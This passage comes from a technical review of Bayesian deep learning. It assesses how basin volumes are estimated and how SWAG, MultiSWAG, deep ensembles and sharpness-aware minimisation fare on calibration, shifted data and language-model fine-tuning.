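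Averaging $r^d$ also makes the estimate depend almost entirely on the longest sampled distance. In a network with 100,000 weights, a direction along which the basin extends 1% farther than the rest contributes $1.01^{100{,}000} \approx 10^{432}$ times as much to the average as each of the others. The estimate can therefore be far too large for a small basin that happens to extend unusually far along one sampled direction.

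Scherlis and Belrose show that even a perfectly ellipsoidal basin defeats the method. The estimator is unbiased, yet with high probability its result is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Suppose the basin has a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. A random direction has a component along every axis, and the narrow ones stop it early. The typical distance $R$ satisfies

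$$\frac{1}{R^2} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{0.01^2}\right) \approx 5{,}000, \qquad R \approx 0.014 .$$

The volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is 0.1. With a million weights, the typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about $7.07^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or $10^{849{,}500}$. The estimator is right on average only because a few extremely rare directions, which no realistic sample contains, would give very large values.

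The comparisons can still be useful despite these errors. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between basins can be larger than the errors, and their rankings were much the same with 50 random directions as with 500. But the method can only rank basins. It can't provide the ratio of masses needed for the correction in the opening example, because its estimates are wrong by hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude.

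### Volumes as the training data grow

Poisoned solutions are artificial, so Fan and colleagues also compared basins that ordinary training produces. On small MNIST subsets, networks trained with more data had smaller basins. The same was true for larger training sets and for CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures). The networks trained with more data also fit the smaller set, so training on that set could in principle have found them, but it never did. Poisoned solutions also had smaller basins, in most cases even when poisoned examples made up only about 3% of the training set.

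This supports the view that training prefers large basins. But on two other tasks, separating points on a spiral called a swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97, training on larger data sets sometimes found basins smaller than others available. The smaller basins may still hold more volume in total if there are enough of them, but Fan and colleagues did not count them. On these tasks, the volumes also varied as much between random seeds as between amounts of data.

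Almost every basin shrank as the data set grew, so a ranking of basins by volume holds only for the data set on which it was measured. In the basin that training found for a small fully connected network on MNIST, the longest distance to the edge was proportional to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, the exponent was $-0.34$. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the distance by about a third on MNIST and by more than half on CIFAR-10. Adding examples often eliminated basins found with little data, because it raised their loss above the cutoff.

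MultiSWAG needs more than a preference for large basins. An optimiser that always ended in the largest basin would pass all of these tests. But if that basin held 5% of the posterior mass, an ensemble of the optimiser's solutions would leave out the other 95%.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose changed the method by measuring volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. The total is therefore always finite, and it is the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in the region. They also define the region by behaviour instead of loss, including networks whose predictions are within a small KL divergence of the trained network's. The resulting volume is closer to the mass of one function, which is what an ensemble has to cover.

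They also stretch the random directions towards the flatter axes, using a running average of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps, and correct for the stretching afterwards. The estimator stays unbiased. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is more than ten times too large at most one time in ten. Because serious overestimates are rare, when two stretches give different estimates, the larger is usually more accurate.

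For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing the trained network at random as one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. An error of one part in a million in that exponent changes the probability by a factor of $10^{360}$. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, so the method is far too imprecise to set mixture weights for MultiSWAG.

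The results give the same ranking as the earlier ones. An image network with 3.4 million weights had a smaller volume when trained on CIFAR-10 with poisoning than without. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

Scherlis and Belrose use these results to discuss the "volume hypothesis", the idea that volume mainly determines which solution training finds. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because SGD's noise gives the wrong distribution inside a basin. They endorse a weaker form, in which the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood that contains it.

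The weaker form resembles the assumption behind equal mixture weights, but its meaning depends on how the neighbourhood is defined. If the neighbourhood includes every starting point from which training flows into the region, the statement is almost true by definition, since training begins at a random draw from the prior. The region's posterior mass, however, depends only on the weights that fit the data, and many of those starting points do not. MultiSWAG requires a region's posterior mass to be proportional to the probability that training reaches it, and none of these volume measurements tested that.

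### How often SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same function

Mingard and colleagues did measure both probabilities. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), they made the problem manageable by defining a function as the list of labels that a network gives to 100 test images. They used MNIST with two classes, even and odd digits, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They then compared two sets of a million functions:

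- For SGD, they trained the network from a million random starts on 10,000 images, stopping each run as soon as it made no training errors.
- For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which gives the exact posterior over functions for an infinitely wide network.

There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label 100 images with two classes. The same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these labelings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

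A repeat of the experiment used 50 test images and replaced 20% of the training labels at random. The table gives the share of each distribution that belongs to functions found by both methods, and the average test error.

| Training labels | Shared functions, share of training runs | Shared functions, share of posterior | Test error, training | Test error, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.70% | 99.96% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
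| 20% random | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

The results with correct labels are the best evidence that training is representative. SGD found functions that cover almost all of the posterior, and almost all its runs gave functions that also appeared in the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. The match became closer with more training data.

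With noisy labels, coverage was still nearly complete, but the proportions were far from those of the posterior. About three quarters of the training runs gave functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. An equally weighted ensemble would give those functions about three quarters of its weight, although together they account for less than 1% of the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing a function's volume from its basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. On an easy task, volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that the function with the larger volume almost always has the larger basin of attraction. Noisy labels reduce the differences in volume, so other influences on training have more effect. This heuristic explanation fits the results. It also implies that equal mixture weights are least reliable on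 ambiguous data, where uncertainty estimates matter most.

The favourable result has limits. A factor of ten is small compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, but it is larger than the factor of six in the opening example. A list of 100 labels is also a coarse description of a network, since two networks that agree on 100 easy digits may differ on unusual images. Using more test images quickly becomes impossible, because doubling their number roughly squares the number of runs required. Finally, the networks were small, and their training stopped early and did not use the SWA schedule, whose high learning rate could change which solutions a run reaches.

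### Samplers started from trained networks

One way to improve on MultiSWAG is to replace its Gaussians with real posterior sampling. Emanuel Sommer and colleagues have developed samplers that train a deep ensemble from different random starts, begin one Markov chain at each trained network, and pool the draws from all the chains. Each chain starts at a good solution, so it does not need a long search to find one. Its draws follow the shape of the posterior around that solution, including curved valleys that a Gaussian cannot follow.

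If every chain contributes the same number of draws and stays near its starting point, the pooled sample still gives every run the same mixture weight. The first kind of solution in the opening example would again get 10% instead of 60%. The shares can improve only if the chains move between the kinds of solution often enough to spend the right amount of time in each.

Kobialka and colleagues give some reason to hope that sampling chains find representative basins in wide networks. In small networks, the chains stayed in separate modes. In larger ones, the distributions of individual weights merged into smooth shapes close to the prior, and the sampler found a wider variety of functions. A chain in a wide network is also less likely to get stuck where every hidden unit outputs zero and the gradient vanishes. For a network with one positive input and $M$ hidden units, the probability that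 every unit outputs zero is $2^{-M}$ if each incoming weight is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Their most practical result is that predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network on a regression task and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They take this as a sign that characterising the posterior by sampling is feasible. The result does show that more chains of the same kind add little, but predictions would also stop improving if all the chains missed the same region, a problem HMC may share. If each chain has a 0.001 probability of reaching a region, 20 chains will all miss it about 98% of the time, however much posterior mass it holds.

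### Mixtures weighted by evidence

Another remedy keeps the Gaussians and changes their mixture weights. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, analyse a mixture with one Gaussian at each local minimum of the negative log posterior. Each Gaussian's mixture weight is its Laplace mass divided by the total:

$$c_k = \frac{p(\hat w_k \mid \mathcal D)\,/\sqrt{\det H_k}}{\sum_j p(\hat w_j \mid \mathcal D)\,/\sqrt{\det H_j}} ,$$

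where $\hat w_k$ is the $k$-th minimum and $H_k$ the Hessian there. A basin counts once however many runs end in it, so the probability of reaching it drops out of the formula. They prove that the distance between this mixture and the posterior shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of observations $n$. They also use the mixture to propose samples that a further step reweights or rejects, which corrects the remaining error of the Gaussians.

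The theory requires a finite number of separate minima, each with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks violate this because they have flat valleys. Their size also makes the guarantee uninformative unless the posterior is almost perfectly Gaussian around each minimum. Egéa and colleagues bound the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, but with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the first term of their bound is about 58 million times $M/\rho^3$, where $M$ bounds the third derivatives and $\rho^2$ is the smallest curvature.

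In a large network, the mixture would probably collapse to a single Gaussian. If the natural logarithms of two basins' masses differ by 7, the larger basin gets 99.9% of the mixture weight, and the volume estimates above differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. Errors in the estimated Hessians would mostly determine which basin gets the weight.

Weighting basins by their exact masses would still give the wrong answer if some basins were missing from the list. Suppose the first kind of solution has 60% of the total mass, spread over 600,000 small basins, and the other 40% is in 4,000 basins, each 100 times as massive. Suppose also that ten training runs typically find one small basin and nine large ones. Equal mixture weights give the first kind 10%. Weighting by mass gives it $1/(1 + 9 \times 100)$, or about 0.1%, which is much further from the correct 60%. When training has found only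 a few of very many basins, the correction must again include the probability of reaching each one.

Evidence weighting is therefore better suited to models with few parameters, where repeated fits can find all the important minima. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, use a weighted mixture of Gaussians for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. Their formulas average 4 to 29 parameters, depending on the task, and they refit each one from 64 starting points after every new observation. For neural networks, fitting the mixture weights to validation data is more practical, but it optimizes the weights for prediction and does not estimate posterior mass.

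## Tests of predictions: accuracy, calibration and shifted data

Most people use SWAG to get better predictions, whether or not it approximates the posterior well. A single SWAG model usually predicts test data better than a single ordinary network. Whether MultiSWAG beats a deep ensemble depends on the number of training runs, the data and the score used to compare them.

### A single SWAG model

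Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with SGD, SWA and several other methods, including temperature scaling, a correction for overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's outputs by a number $T$ before they become probabilities, and chooses $T$ on held-out data. A value above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the predicted class. The table gives the test NLL.

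| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
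| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.821 |

For PreResNet-164, averaging the weights accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement from SGD to SWAG, and sampling around the average accounts for the rest. Sampling improves the confidence estimates but not the accuracy. SWA classifies 80.2% of the test images correctly, SWAG 79.9% and SGD 78.5%.

In the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rows, temperature scaling gives the SWA network between 73% and 96% of the further gain that SWAG gets from sampling. The temperature is a single number fitted on held-out data and contains no information about the shape of a basin, so these scores are weak evidence that SWAG's Gaussian has the right shape. SWAG has the practical advantage of not needing held-out data for this correction, although its learning rate and covariance scale also affect confidence.

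SWAG has a clearer advantage when the test data differ from the training data. Maddox and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, which has almost the same classes but photographs from a different source. For the wide residual network, temperature scaling lowered SWA's NLL only from 1.005 to 0.971, while SWAG reached 0.871. The ECE was 0.141 for SWA, 0.137 with temperature scaling and 0.102 for SWAG. A temperature chosen on CIFAR-10 softens all predictions by the same rule, whereas SWAG softens them most where its sampled networks disagree. The Gaussian therefore contains some useful information about individual inputs, though an ECE of 0.102 is still poor.

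The results on unfamiliar classes are less impressive. Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared the spread of its predicted probabilities on known and unknown classes. On their measure of the difference, where higher is better, SWAG scored 3.31, SGD 3.14 and SWA 1.68. Sampling thus made up for the loss caused by weight averaging, but improved only slightly on SGD.

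On six small regression data sets, SWAG's 95% prediction intervals contained the correct value between 90% and 97% of the time, far better than the 20% to 75% in the artificial regression problems described earlier. But these networks also predict the noise in each output, and a single SGD network with that feature reached 90% to 96%. Most of the intervals' width must therefore come from the predicted noise rather than the spread of SWAG's weights.

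### Small ensembles and averages of SGD iterates

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with small deep ensembles of PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Training runs | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 0.6922 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Mixture of SWAG Gaussians | 3 | 0.6178 |

On NLL, one SWAG model falls between an ensemble of three models and an ensemble of five. The ensemble of three is more accurate, at 82.1%, but its overconfidence worsens its NLL by more than its higher accuracy improves it. SWAG's result is strong for a user who can train only once.

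The comparison does not include an ensemble of three SWA networks, so it does not show what the Gaussians contribute to the mixture of three. Such an ensemble might have accounted for much of the improvement, because a single SWA network already has a much lower NLL than a single SGD network.

They also averaged the predictions of the SGD iterates from which they had built the Gaussian. If SWAG summarized those iterates accurately, its predictions should score about the same. On CIFAR-100, the iterates scored better than SWAG for VGG-16 (0.898 against 0.948, where lower is better) but much worse for PreResNet-164 (0.784 against 0.660) and the wide residual network (0.766 against 0.608).

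A likely reason is that SWAG halves the variance along the path of SGD and replaces the other half with independent noise in each weight. Its samples lie about as far from the mean as the SGD iterates do, but less of that distance is in the steep directions along which SGD moves. If this is the reason, SWAG predicts well on the larger networks partly because its Gaussian differs from the distribution it is supposed to describe.

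### Corrupted images

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 16 ways, each at five levels of severity. For each method, they varied the number of independent training runs up to ten.

On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. On lightly corrupted images, its advantage was large with a few runs and shrank with more. MultiSWA, which uses only the centres of the Gaussians, also typically beat the deep ensemble when there were few runs or the corruption was severe. It uses the same amount of compute as the ensemble, so its advantage must come from the different training schedule and the averaging of weights.

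MultiSWAG's further gain over MultiSWA suggests that sampling within basins helps on damaged images. But MultiSWAG averaged 20 times as many networks per prediction, and any method that lowers its confidence does better on heavily damaged images, because most networks remain far too confident on them. The result is good evidence that MultiSWAG is useful under this kind of shift, but it doesn't establish why.

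### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error often falls at first, rises around the size at which the network can just fit its training set, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and it is stronger when some of the training labels are wrong. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a Bayesian model average should not show it if the prior is sensible and the average covers the posterior well, because a more flexible model should then always predict at least as well as a less flexible one.

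Wilson and Izmailov (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. In the hardest version of the test, they randomly shuffled 20% of the training labels. Networks trained by SGD had a pronounced peak in test error at intermediate widths. A single SWAG Gaussian made the peak smaller, and MultiSWAG, which combined ten SWAG Gaussians, removed it for both error and negative log-likelihood (NLL). MultiSWAG's error fell steadily as they added training runs.

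This supports their view that one basin is not enough. The probable mechanism is that a network barely large enough to memorise wrong labels does so in a way that depends on its random start, and these differences between runs partly cancel when independent runs are averaged. The same cancellation should occur in an ordinary deep ensemble, which the experiment did not include. Wilson and Izmailov also cite work in which carefully tuned weight decay reduced double descent without averaging. The missing peak is therefore evidence for combining several runs, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the Gaussians or whether they should have equal mixture weights.

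### Ensembles of up to 20 networks

These early results suggested that adding a Gaussian around each member of a deep ensemble would generally improve the ensemble. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this with larger ensembles and more varied data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative (SST-2), and molecules whose energy the network must predict (QM9).

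Their design isolates the effect of the Gaussians well:

1. Train 30 ordinary networks from different random starts for each combination of data and architecture.
2. Starting from each trained network, run SGD at a constant rate and build a SWA solution and a SWAG Gaussian. Try 21 or more learning rates and keep the one with the best NLL on held-out data.
3. Draw 30 random combinations of these networks for each ensemble size: 2, 5, 10 and 20.
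4. Compare the deep ensemble with the corresponding MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, using 200 samples in total for MultiSWAG.

They also fitted Laplace approximations to the last layer of each network and refined some of them with a learned transformation that allows non-Gaussian shapes. The table gives the test NLL of the methods related to SWAG. Values for QM9 are negative because the network predicts a density for a continuous quantity, but lower is still better.

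| Data and network | Ordinary, 1 | SWA, 1 | SWAG, 1 | Deep ensemble, 20 | MultiSWA, 20 | MultiSWAG, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller residual network | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10, larger residual network | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller residual network | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| SST-2, small text network | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.401 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
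| QM9, molecular network | −3.091 | −3.160 | −3.152 | −3.356 | −3.424 | −3.382 |

SWAG beat the ordinary network in every row with one training run, but with 20 runs the deep ensemble beat MultiSWAG in every row except QM9. On CIFAR-10, MultiSWAG was still slightly ahead with five members but behind with ten. When five methods were ranked by NLL, with 1 as the best rank, SWAG's average rank worsened from 1.4 for a single model to 3.1 for 20 members, while the deep ensemble's improved from 4.6 to 2.2. The last-layer Laplace methods showed a similar trend. With several members, all methods had about the same accuracy.

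The differences at 20 members are small, and MultiSWAG is a reasonable method at that size. But it needs more computing resources, so it would have to predict noticeably better to be worth using. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a larger deep ensemble to anyone with enough memory to run one.

Their results agree with those of Maddox and colleagues, who compared only ensembles of up to five models, and with Wilson and Izmailov's finding that the advantage shrank on lightly corrupted images. The earlier experiments used ensembles too small, or images too badly corrupted, to show the reversal.

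### Why the Gaussians stop helping

Jordahn and colleagues checked whether the way they drew samples had put MultiSWAG at a disadvantage. With 20 members, 200 samples amount to only ten per Gaussian, so the average might have been too noisy, but drawing more samples brought no further improvement. In the main experiment they had already drawn the same number from each Gaussian, which was slightly better than sampling at random from the whole mixture, except for SWAG on SST-2.

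They then asked whether equal mixture weights were at fault. For the smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used stacking, which chooses the mixture weights that give the best predictions on held-out data. The resulting weights were almost equal. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 when all weights are equal, was 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100. With 20 members, the CIFAR-10 value means a typical weight is within 0.1 percentage points of 5%.

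Equal weights are thus a reasonable choice for prediction, but this does not show that the basins hold equal posterior mass. Stacking gives more weight to members that improve held-out predictions. Networks from the same training recipe predict about equally well, so there is little basis for weighting one above another, even if their posterior masses differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. The weights are also suspiciously even. With only 2,000 held-out images, some members would normally get larger weights by chance, so the fitting procedure itself may have kept the weights nearly equal.

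A more informative check was to multiply every covariance by a factor $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1. When $\lambda$ is near 0.001, MultiSWAG is practically the same as MultiSWA. Shrinking the covariances improved the NLL in nearly every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate $\lambda$ beat both the full MultiSWAG and the deep ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members. The Gaussians can therefore improve an ensemble, but the width that suits one network is too large for a mixture of many.

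Averaging the predictions of several SWAG models can make the result underconfident, because averaging can improve accuracy but can't raise average confidence. The highest class probability in an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the models' highest probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG model is 74.4% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.020, so its average confidence is at most about 76.4%. A mixture of 20 such models can't be more confident on average, yet it is 79.4% accurate, so it must be underconfident by at least 3 percentage points. Its measured ECE is 0.079.

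Ordinary networks are overconfident on their own, so averaging them can improve their calibration. Their ECE on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.066 for one network to 0.019 for two, then rises to 0.049 for 20. Jordahn and colleagues chose each SWAG model's learning rate to give that model the best NLL on its own, which reduces overconfidence before the models are averaged. They suggest that tuning the members jointly might work better. Fitting a single temperature to the whole mixture would also correct part of its underconfidence, and would make it easier to see what else the Gaussians contribute.

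Some of SWAG's apparent benefit also comes from its mean, the SWA solution. With 20 members, MultiSWA beat both the deep ensemble and MultiSWAG on QM9 and on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. In both cases, moving each member to its SWA solution improved the predictions, and sampling around that solution made them worse. On SST-2, by contrast, the extra training that SWA needs led to overfitting, and sampling undid most of the harm.

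Jordahn and colleagues offer further explanations, all of which assume that averaging over the true posterior would predict well. SWAG forces the posterior into a Gaussian shape, and the Laplace methods approximate it only for the last layer. The prior on the weights may be poor. The approximations may also depend on how the network is parameterised, because a Gaussian does not follow the valleys of weights that compute the same function. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but the effect of shrinking the covariances suggests that overly wide approximations are at least one cause.

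### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network should be less certain about inputs unlike its training data. The usual score for this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether networks could detect unfamiliar data. They gave the image networks photographs from other collections, the text network sentences from financial news, and the molecular network molecules from another database. Small mixtures with Gaussians beat deep ensembles on both AUROC for this task and NLL on the ordinary test data. Large mixtures had a slightly better AUROC than deep ensembles but a worse NLL. On QM9, MultiSWA detected unfamiliar data better than MultiSWAG, so even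 in this task the advantage does not always come from sampling.

This trade-off would be expected if the Gaussians were somewhat too wide. Extra noise in the weights changes predictions most on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain them least, so those inputs become easier to recognise. The same noise makes predictions on familiar inputs needlessly uncertain, so the best width for recognising unfamiliar inputs may differ from the best width for predicting on familiar ones.

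### Language models

In an early test on language, Maddox and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the next word and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word. Sampling with SWAG improved perplexity only slightly over SWA, from 56.7 to 56.3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, and from 65.0 to 64.1 on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

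Fitting SWAG to every weight of a large language model would take a lot of memory. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices. They fitted SWAG only to those matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The mixtures had five members, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. The table gives accuracy in per cent and NLL for two of the tasks.

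| Method | Science, accuracy | Science, NLL | Common sense, accuracy | Common sense, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 57.8 | 1.14 | 76.2 | 0.69 |
| Ensemble of five | 57.6 | 1.08 | 76.8 | 0.65 |
| SWA | 63.5 | 1.87 | 77.0 | 0.89 |
| SWAG | 62.3 | 1.12 | 77.0 | 0.79 |
| MultiSWA | 67.3 | 1.19 | 78.8 | 0.63 |
| MultiSWAG | 66.5 | 0.91 | 79.2 | 0.59 |

Onal and colleagues conclude that combining SWA with several runs improves accuracy, and that sampling improves calibration. The conclusion about calibration is more convincing here than in the image experiments. SWA made the model badly overconfident, as it did on SST-2, and sampling corrected this with little loss of accuracy. On the science questions, MultiSWAG came close to the 65.3% accuracy and 0.88 NLL of a more computationally demanding Laplace approximation of all the adapter weights.

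The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less secure. Five fine-tuned models predicted barely better than one, so they probably made nearly the same predictions, and the ensemble was easy to beat. All the runs start from the same pretrained model and may well end in the same basin, as Seligmann and colleagues suspected of their text networks. SWA's high learning rate may have moved the runs further apart. The comparison also used five members, fewer than the number at which MultiSWAG fell behind on CIFAR-10.

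The advantage became less consistent on new kinds of questions. Onal and colleagues fine-tuned models on one set of science questions and tested them on four other sets of questions. On law questions, MultiSWAG was more accurate than a single fine-tuned model (42.5% against 34.4%), but its NLL was slightly worse (1.42 against 1.40). Both NLLs are slightly worse than the 1.39 obtained by giving each of four answers a probability of 0.25. The ordinary ensemble was better than MultiSWAG at recognising unfamiliar questions on all four sets. On the harder science questions, for example, its AUROC was 0.90 against 0.88. Jordahn and colleagues found a slight advantage in the other direction, so SWAG's benefit for this task is not dependable.

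Another test is whether a model's probabilities reflect disagreement among people. Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each test pair, and they often disagreed. On one data set, accuracy was 90.8% for the ordinary model, 91.5% with SWA and 91.6% with SWAG. The cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human labels fell from 0.83 for the ordinary model to 0.75 with SWA and 0.69 with SWAG. When they trained on one data set and tested on another, SWAG matched the human labels better than SWA in each case, but its accuracy was not consistently higher.

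Disagreement between people about a label is different from uncertainty about the weights. Talman and colleagues trained only on the majority label for each pair. With unlimited data of that kind, the posterior would narrow and the model would predict the majority label with near certainty, however much people disagreed. SWAG probably matches the human labels better because it is less confident on difficult pairs, which are also the ones people dispute.

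Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026), in *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*, describe SWAG's practical applications as niche and name language models as one of them. They used SWAG in a network that generates artificial survey and census records, and report better synthetic data with less risk to privacy. This is another practical success for SWAG, but it does not directly test how well SWAG approximates the posterior.

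### Predictive scores and posterior fidelity

A test score measures how close a method's predictions are to the correct labels. Fidelity is how close they are to those of the exact Bayesian model average. Suppose the possible labels of an input have true probabilities $p^*$ and a method predicts $q$. Its expected NLL is

$$H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\Vert\, q),$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the unavoidable uncertainty and the KL divergence measures the mismatch between $p^*$ and $q$. The posterior does not appear in this formula.

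For example, suppose an input has two possible labels, one of which is correct 90% of the time, and the exact Bayesian model average gives that label a probability of only 0.70.

| Prediction | Probability of the likelier label | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian model average | 0.70 | 0.441 |
| Close approximation | 0.72 | 0.423 |
| Poor approximation | 0.88 | 0.327 |

The least faithful prediction has the best NLL and the exact one has the worst. If the label were correct 70% of the time, this order would be reversed, with scores of 0.611 for the exact prediction, 0.612 for the next and 0.726 for the least faithful. NLL therefore ranks predictions by fidelity only when the exact average itself predicts well.

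Theory guarantees that the Bayesian model average has the lowest expected NLL only if one averages over problems whose correct weights come from the prior and whose labels come from the model. A Gaussian prior on the weights of an image network is chosen for convenience, and CIFAR-10 is a single problem that was not drawn from that prior. Wilson and Izmailov write that "Every model is misspecified" and that they would be highly surprised if the unmodified posterior gave the best predictions for almost any realistic data set.

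Good scores can therefore have causes unrelated to the posterior. Temperature scaling, the SWA mean and the averaging of independent runs each produced a large part of the gains described above, and none of them requires a Gaussian of the right width. Good scores on corrupted images are especially hard to interpret because HMC itself did poorly on them.

For the same reason, a poor score doesn't show that an approximation is far from the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues ask why a large deep ensemble beats MultiSWAG if averaging over the posterior is a good idea. MultiSWAG may be closer to the posterior than the ensemble is, and the posterior may predict slightly worse than the ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues found that MultiSWAG was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible, but they can't settle the question because the studies used different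 networks and training.

Shrinking the covariances may have improved predictions because SWAG's Gaussians are wider than the posterior in the directions that affect predictions most. The theory of SGD noise makes this plausible, since it predicts too much variance in the sharpest directions even where the average variance is too small. But Wenzel and colleagues found in their experiments that sharpening the exact posterior also improved predictions, so shrinking might have helped even a Gaussian of the right width.

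Test scores are least informative about basins that training never reaches. MultiSWAG's scores depend only on the networks it contains, so they would be the same whether those basins held 60% of the posterior mass or none. If networks in those basins fit the training data but predict poorly on test data, including them would bring the approximation closer to the posterior but worsen the test score.

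## Experiments that change flatness on purpose

If flat regions hold most of the posterior mass and also predict well, training methods that find flatter solutions should improve both single networks and the averages built from them. Several groups have tested this using training methods designed to favor flat solutions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed the best-known method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM minimises the highest loss within a small radius $\rho$ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves:

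$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

An exact search for the worst nearby point would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ in its direction, which is uphill.
2. Compute the gradient at this higher point, return to the original weights, and use the new gradient for the downhill step.

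With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon).$$

For the loss $\tfrac12(w_1^2 + 25w_2^2)$, the gradient at weights (1, 0.2) is (1, 5). With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM first moves uphill to about (1.01, 0.249), where the gradient is (1.01, 6.23). Its step is therefore about 1% longer than an ordinary one in the flat direction and 25% longer in the steep direction, which makes it harder for training to settle in a narrow valley.

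At a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is $h$, a move of length $\rho$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac12 h\rho^2$. SAM in effect penalises $h$, but a basin's posterior mass depends on all the eigenvalues.

SAM changes every step of training, requires two gradients per step and can end in another basin, whereas SWA only averages weights that SGD has already visited.

SAM computes a second gradient at each step, so Foret and colleagues let the competing SGD runs train for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still lowered the test error of a wide residual network from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10. It is less clear that flatness explains the gain, because SAM's update leaves out some second-order terms of the objective's true gradient, and restoring them in an initial experiment made the results worse.

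### SWA and SAM on 42 tasks

*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* compared ordinary training, SWA and SAM on 42 image, language and graph tasks, with at least three runs of each. It also combined SWA and SAM by averaging the weights that SAM visited. For some of the tasks, the table gives the score from ordinary training and the change in points with each method. The tasks use different scores, but higher is always better.

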